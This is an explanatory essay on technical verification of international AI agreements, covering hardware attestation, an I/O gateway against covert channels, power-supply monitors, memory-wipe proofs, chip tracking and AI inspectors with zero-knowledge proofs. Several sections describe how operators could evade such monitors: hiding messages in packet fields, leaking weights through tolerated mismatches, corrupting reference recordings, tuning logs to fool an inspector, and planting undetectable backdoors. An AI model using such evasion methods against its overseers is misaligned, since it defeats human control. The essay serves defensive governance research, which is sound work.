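The obvious candidate for a trusted measuring device is an AI chip with trusted execution hardware, the basis of confidential computing. The chip uses a key that its manufacturer installed to sign a statement that it is genuine and has loaded a particular program with particular settings. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending such statements to a whole data centre. Operators would combine them with tamper-evident cameras and logged access controls, and let outside auditors check the results.

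The signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's control of its keys. A state that suspects the manufacturer of helping a rival has to assume that the rival can sign false statements. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own. Examining the chip can't rule out tampering, because someone with factory access can make changes that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Researchers have also repeatedly defeated the security of commercial trusted execution hardware.

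Chips could also measure their own work. NVIDIA's H100 already tracks floating-point operations, memory accesses and power, but its designers meant these counters for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary, though good enough for domestic rules with cooperative providers. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip to stop the chip from working once it had used up its licensed allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1% of the chip, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari argues that such hardware only needs to make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, not impossible.

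*A system overview* recommends largely giving up the search for a processor both sides can trust. Each side would use chips it made itself, and the two would jointly inspect only parts too simple to hide anything, such as glass fibre.

### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a data centre's connection to the outside world. All incoming and outgoing traffic passes through a gateway, which hashes the contents of small groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the checker. The operator keeps the data.

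Later, the checker picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to account for the data behind them, either by letting a sealed facility recompute the work or by proving in zero knowledge that the data is a reply from an approved model. In the second case, the hashes serve the same purpose as the signed answers, because they tie the proof to data that actually crossed the cable.

The gateway also has to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. The operator could hide messages in packet fields that can hold almost any value, or in the gaps between packets, so the gateway overwrites these fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields have to stay unpredictable so that outsiders can't hijack the connections, but a side that chose their values alone could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore choose these values together, much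 as they would choose a random sample.

| Part of the gateway | Who relies on it | How the other side guards against abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Processor that hashes the traffic | Checker | The operator gets a copy of every hash and recomputes it |
| Device that re-times the hashes before they leave | Operator | The checker's processor gets a copy of the output and compares it with what it sent |
| Random values for packet fields | Both | Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines them |
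| Fibre splitters that make the copies | Both | Both sides inspect them |

The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one strand continues through both. It contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors and the glass splitters, which is much better than trusting a rival's chip.

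Nobody has yet built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. Their simulation of the cleaning stage handled 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built hardware that does similar cleaning at 100 gigabits per second.

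The largest remaining gap comes from tolerated mismatches in the replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these could hide about 0.1 bits per token when replies are checked by recomputation. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would close most of this gap. By comparison, an operator who faked hardware failures to send signals could leak only about a thousand bits a day.

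The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic, where users' prompts can contain anything. It monitors only traffic crossing the cluster's boundary, so an operator could train a forbidden model and keep it inside. The operator would struggle to get the model out, but could still use it there and send out brief conclusions. Taps on the cables between servers, like the one in the 2026 design for proving training, could detect some of this activity, but they must process far more data.

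All of this assumes the data centre has no other way to communicate. Guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden cables and radio transmitters, and signals can also travel through power lines or as heat. *A system overview* proposes that the two sides continuously monitor who enters, what they touch, and the area around the building. Sensors would also monitor for suspicious radio signals and sound, and send the checker only an alarm. Undeclared clusters elsewhere are explicitly outside the gateway's scope.

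### Listening to the power supply

A sensor on a chip's power cable can reveal something about what happens inside the building without reading any data. When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported such measurements that November for a single NVIDIA H200.

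The checker owns the instrument, a coil that clamps around the cable and measures changes in the current about 200,000 times per second. The operator controls all the software on the GPU but can't touch the coil. Before monitoring begins, the checker records the current while the GPU does each kind of work the operator has declared. In Kimpson's test, the declared activities were reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

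A program then learns what the declared work looks like and scores each new five-second stretch by how unusual it is. Separate recordings of declared work are used to set the threshold for flagging a stretch. The monitor raises an alarm when it has flagged three of five successive stretches, which overlap and start a second apart. It needs no examples of forbidden work, which is an advantage over classifiers that learn to recognise training. Those classifiers do well on the kinds of disguise they have seen, but Kimpson cites studies in which some unfamiliar disguises got past them much more often. One published classifier made the opposite error and labelled all of the declared prompt-reading as training.

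Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, some of it during training he had disguised in five ways. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches containing training. In a day-long test, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Some of these episodes lasted only five seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

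The false-alarm rate needs more testing. The GPU was active for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 monitored GPUs, far too many for inspectors to follow up. An alarm shows only that the GPU did something unlike its declared work. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the GPU ran ordinary scientific-style computations that the operator hadn't declared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself show a violation.

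### The reference recording

The method depends on the recordings of declared work, much as warhead inspection depends on the reference warhead. The checker makes these recordings on the operator's chip, where the operator decides what runs. Kimpson tested what happens when the recordings are wrong and found that some mistakes are obvious but others go undetected.

If the checker's recordings leave out a kind of declared work entirely, the monitor flags that work as foreign. When the recordings lacked idling and prompt-reading, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the failure is obvious to everyone.

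A smaller oversight did more harm. When the recordings that taught the program what was normal left out idling, but the ones used to set the alarm level included it, the alarm level rose too high. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working perfectly. An operator can cause the same failure deliberately by running training while the checker makes the recordings.

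The checker can test for a silent failure by running known training on the GPU and seeing whether the monitor responds. The working monitor flagged every stretch of a plain training run, while the one with the wrong alarm level flagged 0.17%. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss well-disguised training, so the test has to use work that closely resembles what the operator might hide. Kimpson also recommends that the checker make the recordings under conditions where the operator can't train, and spread them over several days. In a rough check, the program used a short recording from one day and flagged 29% of ordinary token generation on other days.

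So the checker has to trust its coil, which it can build and test itself, and the reference, which it can't make without the operator. The operator, in turn, worries that a detailed record of the current might reveal something about its programs, so it would probably insist that the analysis take place inside the building and that only alarms be sent out.

The test used one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The operator in the test didn't adapt its disguises to the monitor, though a state would. Kimpson also didn't test how well the reference would work for a commercial provider, which runs many models under changing loads. The monitor covers only the chips that have a coil.

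### Wiping the memory

A hidden training run has to store its updated weights between steps. If the checker could regularly make the operator erase everything and reload only approved models, the hidden run would lose its progress. But it is hard for the checker to confirm the erasure on machines it doesn't trust.

A proof of secure erasure checks that a machine has erased its old data by making it fill its entire memory with new data. The checker sends a random seed, and the machine computes the new values from it. The checker then asks for the values at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. An operator who kept something else in part of the memory would have to recompute the missing values on demand, and would be too slow.

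To make recomputation slow, each value depends on earlier ones:

value at location n = hash(n, values at certain earlier locations).

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes tests of this method by the engineering firm Amodo Design. They assume a time limit of one millisecond, in which the processor they tested can compute 40,900 hashes. They arrange the dependencies so that recovering any missing value takes at least 65,536, or about 1.6 milliseconds. Some values would be quicker to recompute, so the machine has to discard them and keep only the slow ones. For one memory of 130 gibibytes, the machine would have to compute about 2,000 values for every one it kept, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks reduces the work considerably.

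Scaling up from tests on smaller equipment, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 servers would take 43 minutes without disks, or 3% of the tray's working time at one wipe a day. With 15 terabytes of disks, a wipe could take more than 24 hours, because the test disk averaged only about 160 mebibytes per second over a full terabyte, despite an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. A data centre could avoid most of this delay by keeping its disks outside the trays, or perhaps by filling several disks at once.

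The operator reveals no secrets, because only random-looking values leave the machine. The checker has to trust its own clock. It also has to know how much memory the machine has, because a hidden disk would survive the wipe. The machine must erase all its memory at the same time, or the operator could move data from one part to another. The machine also mustn't be able to fetch answers from another one. *A system overview* puts the delay for a fetch at one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond for local memory. Its author, Cankaya, knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell a fetch from a local read.

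The wipe can't cover all of the machine's memory, because the machine needs a minimal operating system and drivers to carry it out. samdorey expects these to take up less than one gibibyte, about a thousandth of the space needed for a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight. The tests also don't yet cover the memory in network switches. A wipe shows only what the machine holds at that moment, so it limits how much hidden work can accumulate but doesn't reveal what ran between wipes.

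### Finding the other chips

None of these instruments would find the warehouse. A checker can discover undeclared chips only by counting how many exist and looking for the missing ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones.

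New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and the parties could halt production at any factory they couldn't track. The checker has to trust these companies' records or station its own inspectors at their sites.

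Chips bought before the agreement are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimates that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. It also looked for the buildings that house them, but searched only for large sites and found those holding just 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a determined search could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

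Each state can use its own satellites to search for data centers without anyone's permission. The search relies mainly on spotting cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table gives sizes in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

| Size of site | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
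| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records help identify data centres at the same scale if the utility cooperates, but a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

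These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think the other side can rule out a hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the upper end would be difficult to keep secret. Informants may be the best chance of finding it, since a large site needs staff, building permits and suppliers.

A site with 10,000 H100s could break the agreement, since even at 40% of full speed it could pass the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. As training methods improve, a dangerous model will take less computation to train, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit and finding smaller sites.

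## Turning an agreement's rules into provable statements

Even if inspectors had found every chip and both sides trusted every meter, the parties would still have to decide what to prove. A proof establishes an exact statement about committed data, but states would sign an AI agreement to prevent real-world outcomes, such as developers building a model they can't control.

Negotiators have to turn that purpose into a rule, and engineers have to turn the rule into a specification. Part of the purpose can be lost at each step. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the same problem in ordinary software, with gaps between what the specification describes, what the program does and what happens in reality.

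| Purpose | Rule | What a proof can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a much more capable model | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | These steps lead from the committed starting weights to the committed final weights and use at most 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training stops, but people keep using existing models | Inference only | Each sampled output follows from a small input and a limited amount of computing |
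| Nobody uses a dangerous model | Models must be safe | The committed model gives the same answer for every input close to an agreed one |

Rules that count things are the easiest to translate. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a manifest specifies, among other things, which data the developer may use and how much of each kind. A 5% quota for one source becomes a counter and an inequality. The manifest could also include a counter for toxic text, but a program would have to decide which texts are toxic, and any mistakes it made would carry over into the proof.

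### A limit on computing

Many laws and proposals limit or regulate training by the number of FLOPs it uses. For now, regulators depend on developers to report their own totals, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main thresholds. The lowest come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

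| Law or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Safety evaluations |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| Draft treaty, fine-tuning | 10²³ | Prohibition |
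| Draft treaty | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |

The draft would also ban clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A proof can use a running counter to show that a declared training run stayed below any of these numbers. But the counter adds up only what the specification includes, and "the computing used to train this model" can mean several things.

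Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, stops, and uses the result as the starting weights for a second run of the same size. Each run is under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, but the final model has had 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. To prevent this, the total has to follow the weights:

total for a model = total for its starting weights + FLOPs in this run.

Starting weights generated from an agreed random seed have a total of zero. Any other starting weights need their own proof or, if they are older than the agreement, a total that both sides accept.

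A definition of "one run" also has to cover work at several sites. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman's simulations suggest that a developer could reach that total much sooner by combining clusters that are each too small to require registration. The total for a model therefore has to include the work done at any site on every copy that contributed to its weights. Rahman also recommends basing the registration requirement on a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

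Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes and another trains on, is harder to deal with. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, a third of the figure for training. A model with 400 billion weights therefore uses 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write two trillion tokens. Training a model with 10 billion weights on those tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The small model is well under the limit unless the writing also counts, which would put it well over.

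There is a good case for counting the compute a large model uses to write training text for a small one, since the small model may gain much of the large one's ability. The parties would then need to decide how to count that compute when ten models train on the same text, and what to do about text bought from a company that kept no record of how it was made. Whether to count the compute used to generate text also comes up in every reinforcement learning run, because the model writes its own training examples.

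A rule that counts operations must define which ones count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that chips often repeat work during training to save memory. The usual estimate for training is 6 FLOP per weight for each token, but a chip that repeats the whole forward pass does 8. If the rule counts only the operations that training requires, a quarter of the chip's work goes uncounted, and a developer might use that capacity for something else. If the rule counts everything the chip does, an honest developer who repeats the forward pass can train on a quarter fewer tokens.

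### What better algorithms do to the limit

Even if the parties settle all these definitions and every developer proves its total, the limit will become less effective as training methods improve, because the same number of FLOPs will produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They estimate that two well-known open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far above their limit. If better methods halved the computing a given model needs each year, a developer could train the equal of DeepSeek-R1 after two years, or a model that now takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three, and still validly prove that it had stayed within the limit.

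The parties could keep lowering the limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this wouldn't much weaken the monitoring of known chips or the tracking of new ones, but the search for hidden sites would eventually fail.

The draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt has to cover computing, algorithms and data together, since progress in one can make up for limits on the others, and examines 28 candidate ways to verify restrictions on research. The draft treaty relies on methods such as interviews and whistleblower protection. These seem more suitable than proofs, because the claim that nobody is working on better training methods is not a statement about committed data.

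An agreement could also limit a model's performance instead of the computing used to train it. In late 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models with a perplexity below some value. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. If a model gives two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its average loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Liang and colleagues' system for proving a hidden model's loss could, in principle, also prove its perplexity.

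However, this rule requires a developer to prove that its model predicts text badly. A developer can easily make a capable model score badly, even though it can't fake a good score on unseen text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English however capable it was. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

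Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could use them to catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted. Further training after the first, text-predicting stage might also produce a dangerous model without lowering perplexity. They still favour the limit as one part of a wider agreement. That seems reasonable if auditors have enough access, because a proof of high perplexity means very little without them.

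### Inference only

A ban on all training at monitored data centres avoids the need for most of these definitions. Operators could run approved models but not make new ones. The obvious way to enforce this would be with a program that reads any other program and reports whether it trains a model.

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, states that if a property depends on what a program computes, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

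Suppose a perfect detector of training existed. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, discards its results and, if P finishes, trains a model and outputs it. The new program outputs a trained model if and only if P finishes. The detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

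The theorem applies only to a detector that has to handle every program. The parties could instead approve a short list of programs, allow only programs written in a very restricted language, or accept some false alarms. But most of these options require the checker or a trusted machine to read the operator's code.

The limits that Reuter and colleagues proposed for each task leave the code unread. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) defines a property of a data centre's work that depends on its size and not on its meaning. The operator first commits to a frozen copy of its model and code. The work is compartmentalized if the operator can then divide all the traffic into pairs, each with an input x and an output y, such that

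size of x ≤ a, size of y ≤ b, and getting from x to y takes at most c operations.

The parties choose a, b and c. Every task starts from the same frozen copy of the model, so anything the model has learned since that copy was frozen must be included in x.

| Task | Input needed besides the frozen copy | Compared with a long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a prompt of a million tokens | 2 MB | – |
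| Train on a trillion tokens, as one task | 2 TB | A million times the input and about three million times the computing |
| Do one training step on a million tokens | 10–20 TB, for a model like Kimi K3 | Five to ten million times the input |

The third row prevents developers from getting around the second by splitting a training run into steps that each use no more text than a long prompt.

The parties can therefore set a generous input limit. If *a* is 20 megabytes, users can send prompts of ten million tokens, but training on a trillion tokens as one task would need 100,000 times the allowed input. Even a compressed update for a trillion-weight model, at about 27 gigabytes, would be over 1,000 times too large.

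Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to do so. The wide margins make this plausible, but they are narrower for fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, because the operator then has much less to carry from one step to the next.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* turns the rule into a different quantity, which is how much of an output the permitted work fails to explain. The checker picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that an approved computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. If that computation gives a token a probability p, the token can carry about

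−log₂ p

bits of unexplained information. That is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand. A million tokens of the first kind could carry about 19 kilobytes, and a million of the second kind about 1.25 megabytes. The operator could prove the probability in zero knowledge, or one side could recompute the output inside an enclosure that the other side controls.

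Both tests can pass work that defeats the purpose of the rule. In reinforcement learning, a developer uses much of its computing for inference, as the model writes attempts at a task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of the growth in inference depend on whether developers use it to serve customers or to train better models inside the lab. A proof that a reply came from an approved model can't show which of these it was for. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes probably wouldn't slow reinforcement learning much, but developers would need, at a guess, at least a year to work around stricter ones.

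### Whether to verify inference alone

The AI Futures Project, which proposed Plan A, recommends verifying inference first and training later. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference, though she doesn't think such work is useless or ask everyone to switch to verifying training. She says inference-only verification could support a global pause on training, while verifying training is arguably harder but would let some of it continue.

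On technical grounds, rules about inference should come first. Proofs of inference already work for large models, while proofs of frontier training exist only as a design. Bounds on the input, output and computing of inference also need far fewer definitions than a total for the computing used in a training run.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, points out that none of the tools is ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to switch back on. Even an imperfect check on inference is therefore valuable, because the alternative is no inference at all.

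The political argument supports Lui's position. A ban on all training would also stop small medical models and safety research that involves retraining, so governments would have more reason to refuse or abandon it. If negotiators later wanted a cap but only the inference tools existed, they would have to choose between a complete pause and a cap that nobody could check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need about three years to build a deployable proof of concept for training, so waiting until somebody asks for it would be risky.

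A less drastic kind of rule limits the share of a company's computing that goes to certain activities. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly any restriction on AI research needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

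In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which research on making models more capable falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing, while 51% goes to serving customers. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

A company could commit to its list of jobs and prove that the share for capabilities research was less than 20%, without revealing the jobs. The addition is trivial to prove, but someone has to label each job, which is difficult because an experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

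### A rule that models must be safe

The rule "models must be safe" is closest to what most people want from an agreement, but nobody knows how to write it as equations. Researchers can still prove some narrower properties of a hidden network. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving two of them, robustness and fairness.

A network that sorts inputs into classes is locally robust at an input x₀ if small changes to that input never change the result. Formally, for an agreed distance ε,

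label(x) = label(x₀) for every x within ε of x₀.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk from reported symptoms. A typing error in the symptoms shouldn't move the patient to a different risk group. Fairness can be stated in a similar way, such as by requiring that changing an applicant's sex never changes a loan decision.

Testing can't establish such a claim, because there are far too many possible inputs near x₀. PANDA instead uses a known method called CROWN, which replaces each nonlinear function in the network with straight lines that lie above and below it. Suppose a tiny network takes one number x and answers "low risk" whenever

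x − 1.5 × ReLU(x − 2)

is positive, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The parties want to know whether the answer is the same for every x from 1 to 3. Over that range, ReLU(x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and never goes above the straight line 0.5x − 0.5, which joins its two end values. Putting the line in place of ReLU shows that the whole expression is never less than 0.25x + 0.75. That is at least 1 everywhere in the range, so the answer is always "low risk". A few lines of algebra have covered infinitely many inputs.

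In a real network, the prover has to find suitable lines for every nonlinear step and carry the bounds through all the layers. Finding good lines is slow, so the prover does it outside the proof. The proof only confirms that the lines enclose the function, which takes four inequalities for each step. A prover can handle a square root the same way, by supplying the root and proving only that it is correct.

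The weights stay secret, while the architecture, the input x₀ and the distance ε are public. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, PANDA produces a proof in five minutes, and checking it takes ten seconds. Zhong and colleagues report that an earlier system for proving fairness could handle only about 100 parameters.

This is fast progress, but a model with 400 billion parameters is still more than 100,000 times larger. The bounds also tend to loosen with more layers, so a network may be robust and still have no proof of this kind. *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that formal tools can usefully verify even a model with a few billion parameters.

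A bigger obstacle than size is that a proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input, which somebody has to choose in advance. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible ten-token prompts, and nobody can list the ones that matter. A model can also be extremely robust and still harmful, for example if it gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent however the user phrases the request.

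Whether an answer is harmful also depends on facts outside the network, but a specification can refer only to the model's numerical inputs and outputs. For example, the same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless in a textbook but dangerous when it supplies the last missing step in someone's plan.

The parties would probably replace "safe" with "passed these tests". One of the claims that Ansari says verification might cover is that a developer ran a particular safety evaluation and got a particular result. Proofs of inference can tie such a result to the model that customers use, but the agreement would then depend on the quality of the tests. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can give it hidden behaviour that no efficient testing of its outputs will find.

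## Proving the verdict of an AI inspector

Some rules can't be checked with a counter or a test score. For example, the draft treaty that would cap training runs would also restrict research into better training methods. To check compliance with that restriction, someone has to read a laboratory's research logs and decide whether, say, an experiment with a new way of updating weights was routine maintenance or forbidden work. A human inspector from the rival state would learn the methods recorded in those logs.

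*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), from Google and Google DeepMind, proposes using a capable AI model as the inspector. The model reads the secrets, can output only certain things and keeps no memory afterwards. Rivals would still have to agree on whose machine runs the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspected side can run it on its own machine.

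### How the arrangement would work

1. Both sides agree on an inspecting model, its written instructions and the permitted answers, such as "forbidden work" and "no forbidden work". They publish a commitment to all of these.
2. The laboratory commits to its logs as it writes them, for example by publishing a new Merkle root every day.
3. The two sides draw some of the committed logs at random.
4. The laboratory runs the inspector on those logs, on its own machines, and publishes each verdict with a proof.

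Call the inspector's weights W, its instructions p and the log E. The log's commitment is C, and r is the random number used to make it. The laboratory shows that it knows E and r such that

Commit(E, r) = C and f(W, p, E) = verdict.

Proving an AI inspector's verdict is a proof of inference in which both sides can have the model's weights, but the prompt contains the secret. This differs from a company proving a reply, where the weights are secret and the checker has the prompt.

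Proving a model's output takes up to about 100 times as much computing as running the model. That seems acceptable for an inspection, which processes far less text than a public service. The length of the records is a harder problem, because provers for large models have handled about 16,000 tokens at once, and a year of logs may run to many millions. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a way to search long private records that could help. The model reads the records one at a time, adds anything relevant to a running note, and answers from the note at the end. A laboratory could prove each update separately and link the updates through commitments to the note, much as proofs of training link one step to the next.

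The range of permitted answers matters because the proof hides the log but not the verdict. Duddu and He found that a model running in secure hardware could still leak secrets through its answers. They trained their model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. Limiting the model to two fixed answers is simpler, since each verdict then reveals at most one bit. But a checker who could ask 1,000 questions of their choice might learn 1,000 bits, enough for a couple of lines of text, so the parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

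### What the verdict still depends on

The proof removes the need to trust whoever operates the inspector. The laboratory can't substitute a more lenient model, soften the instructions or invent a verdict. But the verdict can still be wrong if the inspector judges badly or the logs it reads are unreliable.

**The inspector has to judge well.** A proof can be valid even when the inspector's verdict is wrong. The parties can test the inspector on logs whose contents they know, but this only measures its average accuracy. Suppose it catches 90% of forbidden experiments and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. In a laboratory that runs 100,000 experiments a year, 100 of them forbidden, it would flag 90 forbidden experiments and about 1,000 permitted ones. Somebody would have to follow up every flag, and the other ten forbidden experiments would each come with a valid proof that the inspector had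 cleared them.

Arms control has mostly avoided relying on such judgements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. Nothing comparable exists for AI, and methods for examining a network's inner workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This applies as much to the inspector as to the models it might inspect. Whoever trained the inspector could have planted hidden behaviour that testing won't find, so neither side should supply it alone. An open model released before the negotiations, or one that the two sides trained together, would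 be a better choice.

**The logs have to be real and complete.** A commitment stops the laboratory from changing a log later, but not from writing a false one or discussing an experiment only in person. The inspector can't correct for this, because it sees only what the laboratory wrote down. Evidence of false or missing logs has to come from elsewhere, such as chip-hours that the logs don't explain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes to be a key part of verification, and they would be especially useful for this problem.

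**The laboratory must not have written the logs to suit the inspector.** This seems to me the hardest condition to meet, because the laboratory needs a copy of the inspector to run it. The laboratory can therefore test drafts of the logs in private and commit only to one that passes. If one rewording in a hundred changed the verdict, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of finding one that did. Designers of single-message proofs face the same problem and make each attempt to cheat almost certain to fail, but nobody knows how to do that for an AI model's judgement.

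One remedy is to choose the inspector after the laboratory has committed to the logs. The parties could judge this year's logs with a model released next year, which the laboratory can't practise on, although a log that fools one model may well fool its successor. Another remedy is to keep the inspector secret from the laboratory. The two sides would then have to run it on encrypted data, which Duddu and He report takes hundreds of seconds per token. Even at 100 seconds per token, reading a log of 10,000 tokens would take more than 11 days.

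### Audits of hidden models

Researchers have already built systems that prove the results of simpler audits. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the most general of these, ZkAudit. A developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. A user can then propose any function F, and the developer publishes F(data, weights) with a proof that the result is correct. The developer can refuse a function that would reveal too much, such as one that outputs the training data.

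| Question | What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film recommender hiding a particular film? | The film's rank to within 5 percentage points, from 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same, more precisely | The rank to within 1 point, from 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs or settings had been different? | A comparison of two training runs | $8,456 |
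| Did the developer train on a copyrighted picture? | None of 1,020 training pictures resembles it | $108 |

Making an audit five times as precise costs 25 times as much, because the error of a random sample shrinks only with the square root of its size. Even the most expensive of these audits cost less than a thousandth of the $13 million that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give as the average cost of a financial audit of a large US company.

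The copyright audit comes closest to an AI inspector. It reduces each picture to a list of features and proves that those features differ enough from those of the copyright holder's picture. The proof shows that the comparison was done correctly, but the parties still have to accept this way of measuring resemblance.

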